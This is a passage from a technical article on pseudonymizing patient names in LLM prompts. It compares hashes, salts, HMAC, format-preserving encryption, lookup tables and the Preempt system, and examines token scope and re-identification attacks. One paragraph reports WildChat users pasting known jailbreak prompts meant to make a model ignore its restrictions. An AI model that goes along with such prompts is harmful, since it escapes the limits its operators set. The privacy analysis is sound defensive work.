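The sign ‖ means that the two texts are joined. The first commenter on Schneier's post replied that with so few possible numbers, a salt would only have slowed the guessing. This is true if the attacker knows the salt, and password systems usually store the salt beside the hash.

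The security researcher Dan Kaminsky explained in the comments on Felten's post for the FTC that a salt prevents an analyst from using a precomputed index of hashes, because the analyst could not have known the salt when building the index. Once the analyst has the salt, finding a Social Security number from its hash takes at most about 2³⁰ attempts, roughly a billion, the same as without a salt.

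What the salt does to consistency depends on how widely the gateway shares it:

- **One salt for everybody.** Keller keeps the same token, but a reader who knows the salt needs to hash the patient list only once to find every patient.
- **A fresh salt for each record.** The reader has to work through the list again for each token. But Keller also gets a new token every time her name appears, so the model can no longer tell that two mentions concern the same woman.
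- **One salt for each patient.** This keeps Keller's token consistent, but the gateway must store a table of patients and salts. If it has to keep such a table anyway, it could store a random token there, which nobody could guess from her name.

Password systems also use deliberately slow hash functions. If one hash took a tenth of a second, a single processor would take about three years to hash a billion Social Security numbers, but only 33 minutes to hash the clinic's 20,000 names.

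Felten first told a commenter that a salt gives a strong guarantee if it is random and secret. After Kaminsky objected that salts are by definition not secret, Felten withdrew the word. He wrote that the number needs to be hashed together with a suitably generated secret "and then protect the secret". Many product descriptions still call such a secret a salt, so someone judging a scheme should ask who can read the extra string and whether it changes from record to record.

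### What the key in HMAC changes

A keyed hash is a fingerprint that only someone with a secret key can compute. The usual construction is HMAC, which applies an ordinary hash function twice:

HMAC(K, x) = H((K′ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K′ ⊕ ipad) ‖ x))

K is the key, and K′ is the same key brought to the length that the hash function processes at a time. The names ipad and opad stand for two fixed, public patterns, and ⊕ combines a pattern with the key bit by bit. The gateway computes a token in three steps:

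1. It combines the key with ipad, appends the identifier and hashes the result.
2. It combines the key with opad and appends the hash from the first step.
3. It hashes that text again, and the result is the token.

The second hash prevents an attack on the simpler method of putting the key in front of the identifier and hashing once. With SHA-256 and some other hash functions, anyone who sees that single hash can compute a valid hash for certain longer texts without the key.

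The key prevents a dictionary attack by anyone who lacks it. An outsider can still list all 20,000 patients but cannot compute their tokens to compare with the log. Guessing the key is infeasible if software generated it at random, because a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A key that an administrator made up, such as the clinic's name and the year, is much weaker, because anyone who knows one patient's name and token can test likely keys against that pair.

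A keyed hash prevents people without the key from reversing the token, but equal inputs still give equal tokens. Keller has the same token in all 12 prompts, so a reader can link them and count how often she appears, exactly as with a plain hash. A keyed hash would have made no difference to Nomi's records of returning shoppers. It also doesn't stop a reader from identifying someone from other details in a prompt, such as being the only church organist in a village.

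Peter Swire described companies whose employees see hashed Social Security numbers without knowing the secret, and suggested that this protects people against insiders. In the comments on his own post, Felten doubted that hashes were much use inside an organisation, because an employee who should not see the number has no use for a hashed one either. That is a good reason to show such employees neither version, but it is less persuasive for a prompt, where the model needs the token to distinguish Keller from her husband.

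HMAC also can't be reversed, even with the key, so the gateway needs a table pairing tokens with names while it waits for an answer in which to restore them. It can delete the table afterwards. When the chat software resends the conversation, the gateway finds the names again, computes the same tokens and rebuilds the table. This keeps tokens consistent without a permanent list of patients in the gateway, but it depends on the detector finding the names every time.

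The length of the token matters too. HMAC with SHA-256 gives 64 hexadecimal digits, far more than anyone wants in a referral letter, so developers often cut it short. "7F3A" has four such digits, which allow 65,536 different tokens. If the gateway cut the hashes of 20,000 patients to four digits, the chance that a given patient shared a token with somebody else would be

1 − (1 − 1/65,536)¹⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 26%

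If two patients shared a token, the model would treat them as one, and the gateway might restore the wrong name. The chance of any such clash in the whole clinic is about 5% with eight-digit tokens and below one in a million with 12 digits.

### A leaked key, an insider and an open gateway

If the key leaks, a keyed hash protects no better than a plain hash against anyone who has the key. That person can hash each entry in the patient list and match the results to the tokens in every log made with the key, including copies that the provider stored months ago. Replacing the key protects only later prompts, and how often to replace it depends on how long tokens must stay the same. The clinic should at least keep the key off the server that holds the log.

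Anyone entitled to hold the key can do the same without breaking in. Limniotis classifies keyed hashing as irreversible because even the key holder cannot calculate a name from a token. The key holder can still check whether a given name belongs to a given token, which he calls verifiability. In a clinic, irreversibility gives patients little protection, because an administrator with the key and the patient list can check all 20,000 names in an instant. If an outside company runs the gateway, the clinic has to trust that company too. Destroying the key ends verifiability for everyone, and is worth doing once nobody needs new tokens that match the old ones.

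Users can also learn tokens through the gateway. Suppose a receptionist at the clinic is allowed to use the chat window and read the pseudonymized log. If she asks a harmless question that mentions Maria Keller, the log will show her prompt with PERSON_7F3A in place of the name. She can then search for that token and find the physician's conversation about the antidepressant, without ever seeing the key or the lookup table. Neither a stronger hash function nor a random token would stop her, because the gateway uses the same token for Keller in everyone's prompts.

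The clinic can reduce this risk by not letting anyone both submit prompts and read the log. It can also record requests and limit how many names one account may submit, which would catch somebody working through the whole patient list but not a receptionist curious about one neighbour. Using different tokens for different conversations would stop her in this case, because the neighbour's token in her prompt would no longer match the one in the physician's.

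### Encryption that keeps the format

Encryption also computes the token with a secret key, but the same key turns it back into the identifier:

t = E(K, x) and x = D(K, t)

E encrypts and D decrypts. The gateway can restore Keller's name from the token and the key, without a table. But an attacker who steals the key can also decrypt the tokens, including those for names they would never have guessed. With a keyed hash, an unusual name that appears on no list stays hidden even if the key leaks.

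Limniotis notes that encryption is deterministic only if the gateway reuses both the key and the initialisation vector, a starting value that need not be secret. Most encryption software changes this value every time to conceal that two messages are the same, so a developer who uses the default settings may get a new token for Keller at every mention. Public-key encryption, which lets anyone encrypt but only one party decrypt, also adds fresh randomness by default. Without that randomness, anyone could encrypt a list of names with the public key and look for matches, as with a plain hash.

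Ordinary encryption produces strings that don't resemble the original. AES, the most common cipher, would turn patient number 4471-0926 into at least 32 hexadecimal digits. Format-preserving encryption instead produces another number of the same length and pattern. In *Prϵϵmpt*, Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a Social Security number, 055-46-6168, that becomes 569-83-4469. The method works like a secret shuffle of all the valid values, in which each value gets exactly one replacement and the key determines the order. Developers have to define the valid values carefully. Another example in the paper turns an internet address into 97.381.64.35, which is invalid because no part of an address may exceed 255.

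A name has no comparable pattern. The gateway could encrypt letters as letters, which usually gives gibberish, or shuffle a prepared list of names, but then it has no token for a surname missing from the list. Realistic tokens are also risky, because if the gateway fails to restore an encrypted patient number in a finished letter, the letter may carry another patient's real number and still look correct.

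Small sets are a problem for this kind of encryption even when the key is safe. The US standards institute, NIST, approved two methods, FF1 and FF3, in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2016). The standard required at least 100 possible values and recommended a million. Researchers then found weaknesses that appear when the set is small, and a first draft revision in 2019 made the million compulsory and repaired FF3. Another researcher found a flaw that also affected the repaired version, so the second draft (Dworkin and Mouha, 2025) drops FF3 and keeps FF1.

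NIST accepted comments on the second draft until April 2025. In March 2026 its website still listed the revision as a draft and the 2016 standard as final. In *Comments on NIST 800-38G Methods for Format-Preserving Encryption* (2025), Ericsson complains that only one approved method is left and asks NIST to hold a competition for new ones. An organisation that starts now should choose FF1 and check that each field has enough possible values before encrypting it. The clinic's eight-digit patient numbers easily have enough, but birth dates and five-digit postcodes do not, because a century contains only about 36,500 days and there can be at most 100,000 five-digit postcodes.

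### Random tokens in a lookup table

A gateway with a lookup table draws a random token the first time it processes an identifier, checks that the token is not already in use, and stores the pair. Because the token is not computed from the name, someone who has only the log cannot test any guess, however short the patient list. Four hexadecimal digits would be enough for 20,000 patients, because the gateway can draw again whenever a token is taken.

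Security depends entirely on keeping the table secret, and unlike a key, the table is large and keeps changing. Every gateway server has to read the same version. If two servers process Keller's name at the same moment and each creates a token, she will appear to be two people. If the table is lost and the clinic has no recent backup, she gets a new token in the middle of her insurance appeal, and the gateway can't restore the old one. The clinic can encrypt the table, but then it also has to protect a key.

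Numbering patients in order of appearance is a simpler variant, which Limniotis mentions as pseudonymization without any cryptography. Labels such as PERSON_1 and PERSON_2 reveal little within one conversation, but numbering patients across a whole clinic would reveal roughly when each one first appeared in a prompt.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reject lookup tables for prompts because a table grows with every new identifier, each user needs a separate one to prevent leaks between users, and storing personal details after a session creates a privacy risk. The growth hardly matters at a clinic, where 20,000 rows fit in a small file. The objection to storage is more serious, because a break-in exposes every name in the table. They also argue that stored tables complicate deletion requests, but the clinic can delete Keller's row and leave the other patients' tokens working, whereas a key that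 can restore one patient's name can restore them all.

### Preempt

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues presented an alternative, a program called Preempt, in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference. It runs on the user's own device or on the organisation's servers, and it treats the provider as the adversary. It stores a key for each user but nothing from earlier sessions. With that key, the secretary could still restore the names in an old answer weeks later. Because each user has a separate key, Keller would have one token in the secretary's prompts and another in the physician's.

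Preempt divides sensitive details into two classes. The model needs only the format of names, card numbers, telephone numbers and similar details, so Preempt encrypts them with format-preserving encryption and decrypts them in the answer. The second class is numbers the model has to reason with, such as an age or a salary. If encryption changed a patient's age from 55 to 9, the medical advice would be useless, so Preempt adds random noise and sends a number that is probably close to the original.

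The noise follows a rule called metric differential privacy. For any two true values x and x′, and any set O of possible outputs, the noise mechanism M must satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

Here d is the distance between the two values, and ε is a setting the user chooses. A smaller ε means more noise. The rule makes neighbouring values hard to tell apart, so an age of 55 produces nearly the same outputs as 56, but a reader can still tell 55 from 15. The true value is always the most likely output, and nearer values are more likely than distant ones. If a prompt contains several such numbers, Preempt divides ε among them. It can also account for how numbers depend on each other, so that a changed age and birth year still agree.

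Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define the guarantee by a game. An adversary writes two prompts that differ only in their sensitive details. Preempt picks one by a coin flip and shows the adversary its sanitized version, and the adversary guesses which one it was. The adversary's advantage is twice the probability of guessing correctly, minus one. It is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for somebody who is always right. Their theorem states that

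advantage ≤ e^(lε) + a negligible term

where l is the largest difference between corresponding numbers of the second class, and the negligible term covers the chance of breaking the encryption. As printed, this bound excludes nothing, because e^(lε) is never below 1 and the advantage can never be above 1. But the rule for the noise does imply a useful limit, by a standard argument in differential privacy. Leaving the encryption term aside, the advantage is at most (e^(lε) − 1) / (e^(lε) + 1). For two prompts in which a patient's age differs by five years, that is 0.24 with ε = 0.1, so the adversary guesses correctly at most 62% of the time. With ε = 1 it is 0.99, which is hardly a promise at all.

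The guarantee covers one session. If the secretary mentions Keller's age in eight prompts and Preempt adds fresh noise each time, the limit on what a reader can learn grows as if ε were eight times as large. The reader would know from Keller's consistent token that the eight ages belong to one person. The theorem also assumes that the detector finds every sensitive detail, although another theorem treats missed details as additional leakage. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues exclude whatever a reader can infer from a prompt's context, so the guarantee does not cover the organist of Lindenried.

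The tests show that encrypting names reduces the model's performance only slightly. The table gives results with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Papillon, an earlier system, uses a local model to rewrite the request without personal details before sending it. The BLEU scores here are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Original prompt | Preempt | Papillon |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, sentences with names (BLEU) | 0.287 | 0.278 | 0.175 |
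| English to French, sentences with names (BLEU) | 0.432 | 0.419 | 0.290 |
| English to French, sentences with sums of money (BLEU) | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.299 |
| Questions about book and film summaries (similarity to the answer for the original text) | – | 0.934 | 0.854 |

In the last task, an answer to an unrelated question would score about 0.15. With the other two models tested, Preempt scored 0.84 and 0.85. It also answered every question correctly in two tests that required finding facts in a supplied text, one about online orders and the other about which credit card balance was higher.

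Adding noise to the numbers harmed the answers more. On questions about companies' financial reports, the median error was 40% with ε = 0.1, 4.1% with ε = 1 and 2.4% with ε = 2, compared with zero for the original figures. The clinic would face the same conflict with medical records, because a lower ε protects a value better but distorts it more. Preempt also leaves the altered numbers in the answer, since it keeps no record of the originals. A neurologist might receive a letter that gives a 55-year-old woman's age as 53, unless the secretary noticed and corrected it.

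Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 31 questions that required finding a fact in a text, with the identifiers replaced in three ways. It answered all 31 correctly with format-preserving encryption, 24 with random replacements in the wrong format, and 22 with AES strings. This is a good reason not to put long encrypted strings into prompts. But the experiment did not include short labelled tokens like ID_C209, which Beskorovainyi found even small models copy reliably, so it doesn't show that the clinic needs format-preserving encryption.

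### The options compared

For the clinic, a random lookup table is the simplest safe choice if one gateway serves everybody and the table is on a different system from the log. A keyed hash with a temporary table suits an organisation with many servers that must agree on tokens without sharing a list of patients. Format-preserving encryption is mainly useful where other software would reject a number in the wrong format. In the comparison table, "the gateway" includes anyone who can submit a name to it and see the token it returns.

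| Method | Who can compute a token | Who can reverse it | Is it consistent? | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Anyone | Anyone with a list of likely identifiers | Yes | Nothing, so nothing protects it |
| Hash with one known salt | Anyone who has the salt | Anyone with the salt and a list | Yes | Nothing, as with a plain hash |
| Hash with a fresh known salt for each record | Anyone who has the salts | Anyone with the salts and a list, one record at a time | No | Nothing, as with a plain hash |
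| Keyed hash (HMAC) | Key holders and the gateway | Key holders with a list, or anyone with the temporary table | Yes, while the key is the same | The key and the temporary table |
| Encryption with a fixed starting value, including format-preserving encryption | Key holders and the gateway | Key holders, without a list | Yes, while the key is the same | The key |
| Encryption with a fresh starting value | Key holders and the gateway | Key holders, without a list | No | The key |
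| Random lookup table | Only the gateway | Anyone with the table | Yes, while the table exists | The table |
| Preempt, names and formatted numbers | Holders of the user's key and the gateway | Holders of the user's key | Yes, for one user | The user's key |
| Preempt, ages and amounts | Nobody, because the noise is random | Nobody exactly, though the result is close to the original | No | The original number |

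## Choosing how long a token stays the same

No matter how well the gateway hides Maria Keller's name, someone reading the logs can still search for her token, PERSON_7F3A, in other prompts. The results depend on the token's scope, which can be one message, one conversation, one user (the member of staff who types the prompt, not the patient) or the whole organisation.

### Counting the pairs

If n prompts contain the same token, a reader can link n(n − 1)/2 pairs of them. Each prompt pairs with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. The table applies this formula to Keller's 12 prompts. The secretary wrote eight of them in two conversations, and the physician wrote four in one. The last column counts the other prompts that the token connects to the organist if somebody recognises her in the first prompt of conversation A.

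| Scope of the token | Prompts that share a token | Pairs a reader can join | Further prompts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | None | 0 | 0 |
| One conversation | 4, 4 and 4 | 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 | 3 |
| One user | 8 and 4 | 28 + 6 = 34 | 7 |
| Whole organisation | 12 | 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 | 11 |

With a new token for each message, the model can still distinguish Keller from her husband within one request, which is enough for a single letter. Follow-up questions are harder because when the chat software resends the earlier turns, the gateway has to use the newest token throughout the history, or Keller will appear to be two women. The provider then stores the same sentences several times under different tokens, and a reader can match them by their wording. The zero in the table therefore counts only linkage through the tokens themselves.

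A token that lasts for one conversation removes that difficulty, and the model can follow Keller from the first draft to the last correction.

User scope also lets the model recognise her when the secretary moves from the referral to the insurance appeal, provided the chat service remembers earlier conversations. Preempt works this way, using a separate key for each user. But user scope separates prompts by who typed them, regardless of how sensitive they are. If the physician dictated conversation C and the secretary typed it, all 12 prompts would carry the same token and the count would be 66 again.

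Organisation-wide tokens link everything written about Keller into a single history, regardless of which user wrote it. Moving from conversation to user scope adds 16 pairs, all between conversations A and B, which a reader could probably have matched by her birth date. Moving from user to organisation scope reduces her privacy the most, because it adds 32 pairs, each connecting the antidepressant to her numb hand or her insurance dispute.

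The gap widens as a patient's record grows. A patient with 120 prompts, split into 30 conversations of four prompts each, has 180 joinable pairs of prompts under conversation scope and 7,140 under organisation scope.

### ENISA's three policies

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses its own names for these choices in *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019), which defines three policies for an identifier that occurs several times in two databases. Deterministic pseudonymization uses the same token every time, in both databases. Fully randomized pseudonymization uses a new token at every occurrence. Document-randomized pseudonymization also uses a new token at every occurrence within a database, but repeats the same set of tokens in the other database.

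The agency illustrates the difference with five data packets that two computers send each other. With deterministic tokens, an analyst can see that there are two computers and count how many packets each one sent. With document-randomized tokens, there appear to be ten computers. Document-randomized tokens in a prompt about Keller and her husband would likewise make the model take each mention for a new person.

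ENISA's *Deploying Pseudonymisation Techniques* (2022), written for the health sector, defines the middle policy, document-randomized pseudonymization, differently. Under its definition, the same data gets the same token "only within a consistent scope". One token per conversation fits this definition but not the one from 2019.

| Policy | Keller named twice in one prompt | The gateway processes the same prompt again |
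|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One token | The same token |
| Document-randomized, 2019 definition | Two tokens | The same two tokens |
| Document-randomized, 2022 definition | One token | The same token, if the scope is the same |
| Fully randomized | Two tokens | Two new tokens |

A buyer who reads "document-randomized" in a product description should therefore ask whether a person named twice in one prompt gets the same token both times. Full randomization is too strict for prompts. The 2019 report rates it as the best protection, but it prevents any comparison between databases.

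### Separate keys for recipients and periods

A gateway that uses a keyed hash can narrow the scope by changing the key. It can derive a key for each scope from one master key and compute the tokens with that:

K_s = HMAC(K, s)

t = HMAC(K_s, x)

K is the master key, s is a label such as "conversation A" or "July", and x is the identifier. Someone who obtains only July's key can test names against July's tokens and no others. A gateway that uses a lookup table gets the same result by starting a new table for each scope.

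The label can also stand for a recipient. The 2019 ENISA report suggests using separate keys for separate sectors, so that an email address gets a different pseudonym in each. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* (2025), an explanation of European guidance, describes pseudonymizing data differently for outside recipients than for internal use, which reduces the impact of a breach. The clinic might use one key for prompts to the model's provider and another for files sent to a transcription company. If an intruder copied both collections, Keller's tokens would not match.

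Giving each recipient different tokens works less well when two recipients hold the same text. The clinic's log contains the same prompts that the provider stores, so someone with both copies could match them sentence by sentence and see which tokens correspond.

Keys can also change over time, which is called rotation. Suppose the clinic uses organisation-wide tokens but starts a new key on 1 July. Conversation A and the first two prompts of conversation B fall in June, and the rest of B and all of C fall in July. Six prompts then share the token PERSON_7F3A and six share PERSON_B81D, so a reader can link 30 pairs of prompts (15 + 15) instead of 66.

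### Text that spans two periods

The insurance appeal in conversation B is a problem because it began under one key and continues under another. When the secretary writes her third prompt in July, the chat software resends the two from June, and the gateway can treat those earlier prompts in three ways.

- It can leave the June token in the old turns and use the July token in the new one. The model then reads about two women, and a human reader can guess from the context that they are the same.
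- It can put the July token everywhere. The model is no longer confused, but the provider now has June's sentences twice, once with PERSON_7F3A and once with PERSON_B81D. Anyone who compares the two copies learns that the tokens belong together, and all 66 pairs are joinable again.
- It can keep using the June key for any conversation that began in June. Eight prompts then share the June token and four the July token, which makes 28 + 6 = 34 pairs. The appeal stays coherent, but the clinic has to keep the June key in use until the insurer decides.

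The last option is the natural choice for the clinic because it is the only one that avoids both confusing the model and giving the reader two labelled copies of the same text.

Repeated text is good enough evidence to join records in practice. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected 2.7 million chatbot requests, each containing the conversation so far, and joined them into just over a million conversations by matching the repeated history together with users' IP addresses and browser details. Some users' IP addresses changed partway through, so the researchers relaxed the requirement that addresses match and relied on the other evidence.

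Narrow scopes have the same weakness even without rotation. If the secretary pastes the finished referral letter from conversation A into conversation B, the provider receives the same letter twice, with a different token for the patient in each copy.

### What rotation costs

Some chat services keep notes from earlier conversations and show them to the model later. A note about PERSON_7F3A is useless once Keller's token has changed to PERSON_B81D. The clinic can avoid this by keeping the notes on its own systems under her patient number and having the gateway insert the relevant ones with her current token.

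Auditing takes more work. To find every prompt about Keller from the past year, an auditor must compute Keller's token with each period's key. The computation is quick, but the clinic must keep the old keys, and anyone who steals them can do the same search. Destroying a key prevents the search for its period only if the clinic generated that key independently. If the clinic derived it from a master key, whoever holds the master key can derive it again.

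Long cases limit how often the clinic can rotate keys. Monthly keys suit referral letters that staff finish in an afternoon. In an appeal that lasts nine months, however, the tokens would change eight or nine times unless the clinic kept an old key in use for most of a year. Tying keys to conversations instead of calendar months avoids this choice because each key lasts as long as its case.

### WildChat's hashed addresses

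WildChat is an example of a very wide token scope in a dataset that anyone can download. Zhao and colleagues gave people free access to OpenAI's models through a public website, without requiring an account, in return for consent to publish their conversations. They used Presidio and other tools to remove names, telephone numbers and similar details from the text. They then published each conversation with the user's country and state, a hash of the IP address, which identifies an internet connection, and two browser headers. One header describes the browser and the other lists the languages it accepts.

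The hashed address is a deterministic token for the person typing, much like the user numbers in the search logs that AOL published in 2006. Zhao and colleagues wrote that the data could let researchers link conversations from the same user, though they did not publish such links.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) made the links in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* by treating every combination of hashed address and the two headers as one person. After filtering a later and larger edition of WildChat, they had 172,509 conversations from 25,357 presumed users, about seven each. They used these groups to test whether the text alone could reveal who wrote a conversation, and found that it sometimes could.

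As with Nomi's returning shoppers, a secret key would not have prevented this. A key matters for hiding the address itself. *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* reports that an ordinary laptop took about two and a quarter minutes to try all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses against a hash made without a key.

The grouping splits one person into several when they use both a phone and a laptop, or when their internet provider gives them a new IP address. Pham and colleagues point out that such splits can only lower the success rate they measured. The grouping can also merge several people into one, such as students who share a university network and use the same browser in the same language. The researchers also removed many near-identical conversations that seemed to come from bots.

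Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used the hashed addresses without the headers. They tried to exclude shared networks by dropping every address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses and 677,000 conversations, an average of about 218 per address. They still call the method "far less reliable" than the account logins and cookies that identify users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Because WildChat had no accounts, nobody can check how many of the presumed users are real individuals.

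These errors give the people in the data only limited protection. If a researcher splits one person's conversations into two groups, that person is still exposed within each group, and if the researcher merges them with a stranger's, the person may be blamed for the stranger's questions.

The token can also expose people who never used the chatbot. *WildVis* (2024) describes a tool for browsing WildChat in which clicking a hashed address shows all of that user's conversations. Its developers found several entries from one address about visa applications that contained personal details. The user's other conversations suggested that these entries came from an immigration firm, which had disclosed sensitive information about its clients.

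### The case for a wide scope

Linking conversations also helped to document misuse. An earlier study had found journalists using the chatbot to paraphrase existing articles, and *WildVis* used the hashed address to retrieve all 15 conversations that the study had analysed. If each conversation has a new token, a moderator may notice one suspicious request but miss the pattern.

Lasting tokens also show whether a problem comes from many people or a few. Zhao and colleagues counted how often users pasted in well-known prompts meant to make a model ignore its restrictions. One prompt appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 addresses, while another appeared 2,337 times and came from 531. Blocking a few accounts might reduce use of the first prompt more than use of the second.

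Research on repeated use depends on lasting tokens even more. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users through 812,650 conversations in 2024. Across all users, messages grew more complex over six months, mostly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Individual users barely changed. With a new token for each conversation, the researchers would have seen the trend but could not have told whether people were learning to use the chatbot or new users were behaving differently.

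These are good reasons to keep a stable token for the person who types the prompt, but not for the person mentioned in it. The clinic can record the secretary's account under one lasting token in a restricted log and still give Keller a new token in every conversation. Catching staff who look up a neighbour or a celebrity does require tracing the patient, but an auditor with the master key can find those prompts without every log reader being able to do the same.

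Continuity of care is the strongest argument for a lasting patient token, but it does not require the provider to recognise a patient from an earlier conversation. In an example from ENISA, a laboratory keeps the records of a patient called Anne together by filing all her results under an identifier assigned on her first visit. Keller's physician might likewise want the model to consider her numb hand before changing the antidepressant, since some of these drugs can cause numbness. The clinic's records already link the numbness and the antidepressant under her patient number, so the gateway can put both in one prompt with one new token.

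Contacting a patient later doesn't require a wide scope either. The European Data Protection Board's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) describes a medical advice app whose quality-control staff see only pseudonymized data. If they discover that a patient received wrong advice, they pass the pseudonym to a separate team that can identify and notify the patient. The clinic must be able to reverse the token from that one conversation for as long as a warning might be necessary, but the token need not appear anywhere else.

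Long-term health research is different because its purpose is to link records. In another EDPB example, a data centre combines hospital records with information about workplace hazards, while a separate trust centre holds the means to match the pseudonyms. *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) describes pseudonymization as a trade-off because it can protect confidentiality but also make records from different sources easier to link. A clinic that joins such a project can use a separate key for it, so that Keller keeps one token throughout the study and the researchers cannot match it to the tokens in her everyday prompts.

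## What consistent tokens reveal without being reversed

Suppose nobody has stolen the clinic's key or lookup table, and the gateway has found every mention of Maria Keller's name. If the clinic uses one token per patient everywhere, a log reader can still learn a lot about PERSON_7F3A from the pattern of the tokens and the words around them.

To see the pattern alone, imagine Keller's 12 prompts with everything deleted except the dates, the accounts and the tokens for people:

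| Dates | Account | Prompts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | User 14 | 4 | PERSON_7F3A, PERSON_A41C |
| 24 June and 8 July | User 14 | 4 | PERSON_7F3A, PERSON_2E90, PERSON_58D0 |
| 10 July | User 3 | 4 | PERSON_7F3A |

The reader doesn't yet know that PERSON_A41C is the neurologist, PERSON_2E90 is Keller's husband Martin, and PERSON_58D0 is the clinic doctor who ordered the scan.

### The same person again

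All three rows contain PERSON_7F3A, so the reader can link them.

Bellare, Boldyreva and O'Neill (2007), in *Deterministic and Efficiently Searchable Encryption*, asked how much privacy is possible when encryption always turns the same text into the same ciphertext. They studied public-key encryption, where the guessing that defeats plain hashes also works, so they conclude that no privacy is possible if the text comes from a small set. Their definition therefore promises secrecy only for texts that are hard to predict, which they measure by min-entropy, μ:

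Pr[x = v] ≤ 2^(−μ) for every possible value v

The larger μ is, the less likely even the best single guess. For a name drawn at random from the clinic's 20,000 patients, μ is about 14.3. One of their schemes takes an ordinary randomized encryption method and replaces its random numbers with a hash of the text. For this scheme they prove that

advantage ≤ a + 2qn / 2^μ + 2qp

Here q is the number of hashes the attacker computes, n is the number of encrypted texts, a is the attacker's advantage against the original randomized method, and p is the probability of the most likely public key. Both a and p are tiny in a secure system. For one name from the patient list, the middle term reaches 1 when q is 10,000. An advantage can never exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee once the attacker computes that many hashes.

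A secret key stops the guessing but, as with HMAC, leaves the repetition visible. In the security test that Bellare and colleagues describe for secret-key encryption, an attacker submits pairs of names. The system encrypts either the left name in every pair or the right one in every pair, and the attacker has to work out which. The rules forbid using a name twice on the same side. Otherwise the attacker could submit (Keller, Keller) followed by (Keller, Berger), and two equal tokens would show that the system was encrypting the left side. This attack would work against every deterministic scheme, however good its key. The public-key definition also excludes repetition from the test, since it compares only lists of texts that repeat in the same places.

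A vendor's tokens can therefore have a valid security proof and still leave the whole pattern of repetition in the log. Bellare and colleagues analyse blurring the pattern in a database by shortening the searchable tags until several values share one. The recipient then filters out the false matches. In a prompt, giving two patients the same token would merge them into one person.

### Who appears most often

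Counting tokens shows that PERSON_7F3A appears in 12 prompts. If most patients appear in one or two, Keller is among the clinic's most demanding cases, and a receptionist may have a fair idea who those patients are. A provider could also learn about the clinic itself by counting how many different patients the clinic discusses in a month and how many of them are in dispute with an insurer.

Frequency can reveal much more when there are few possible values and their usual proportions are known. Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tested this on real patient records from the 200 largest hospitals in a 2009 US survey, which had between about 13,000 and 122,000 patients each. They simulated a database that encrypts each column deterministically so that it can still be searched for equal values. They gave the simulated attacker the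 encrypted columns and reference statistics from the 2004 edition of the survey, which covered mostly different hospitals.

The basic method is frequency analysis, which the Arab philosopher al-Kindi described in the ninth century. It pairs the most common ciphertext with the most common value in the reference data, and so on down the list. A newer method that minimizes the overall mismatch in frequencies recovered exactly the same values as frequency analysis.

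| Column | Possible values | Patients whose value the attack recovered | Share of hospitals where it did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 2 | All | 100% |
| Risk of dying | 4 | All | 99% |
| Severity of disease | 4 | All | 51% |
| Race | 6 | At least 60% | 69.5% |
| Who pays | 6 | At least 90% | 37.5% |
| Main diagnostic category | 25 | At least 40% | 27.5% |
| Age | 125 | At least 10% | 84.5% |
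| Length of stay in days | 365 | At least 83% | 50% |

Recovering who died is easy, because the rarer of the two ciphertexts must mean death. Age is much harder, since many ages are about equally common. Length of stay has the most possible values, but the attack recovered it well because most patients leave within a few days. Recovery depends more on how uneven the frequencies are than on how many values there are. The attack worked nearly as well with a public file of Texas hospital patients as its reference data, though it was somewhat less accurate for race and diagnosis.

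These rates don't apply to patients' names in prompts. A clinic has thousands of names, and most appear so rarely that their counts are tied. No public table shows how often each patient comes up in a clinic's prompts, either. The nearest equivalent is the appointment book, which is useful to few people besides the clinic's staff. Recovering names from frequency alone should be even harder than recovering ages.

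The results apply to anything else the gateway replaces from a short list. If it gives each insurer, ward or common drug a lasting token, the most frequent insurer token probably stands for the region's largest insurer. Such a token hides little even if the key is perfectly secure. Tokens that last for only one conversation are much safer from this kind of counting, because a reader can't add up their appearances across the log.

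In free text, the sentences around a token also give clues to its meaning. The attacker in Naveed and colleagues' study saw only columns of ciphertext, without this context. A reader of "DRUG_3 has lifted her mood, but she sleeps badly" can guess that DRUG_3 is an antidepressant without counting how often the token appears.

### Who appears with whom

The table of Keller's tokens also shows her connections. If PERSON_2E90 never appears without PERSON_7F3A, while PERSON_58D0 appears with 140 other patients' tokens, the reader can guess that PERSON_2E90 is a relative and PERSON_58D0 is a doctor. If the detector misses Martin Keller's name in one prompt, the reader can use his token to identify his wife.

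Such patterns can sometimes identify people without names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, took a map of who followed whom among 224,000 Twitter accounts and treated it as if the names had been removed. They compared it with a map of contacts among 3.3 million accounts on the photo-sharing site Flickr. *An Efficient and Robust Social Network De-anonymization Attack* (2016) describes their algorithm as the first to re-identify people in social networks on a large scale.

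The algorithm started from 150 pairs of accounts the researchers knew belonged to the same people. It then looked for further pairs whose neighbours it had already matched, and used each new match to find more. The researchers checked the results against about 27,000 pairs they had matched separately by username or real name. Less than 15% of these users' relationships appeared in both networks. The algorithm still identified 30.8% of the pairs correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and made no match for 57%, in a count that gave more weight to well-connected users. Of the wrong matches, 41% were direct contacts of the right person.

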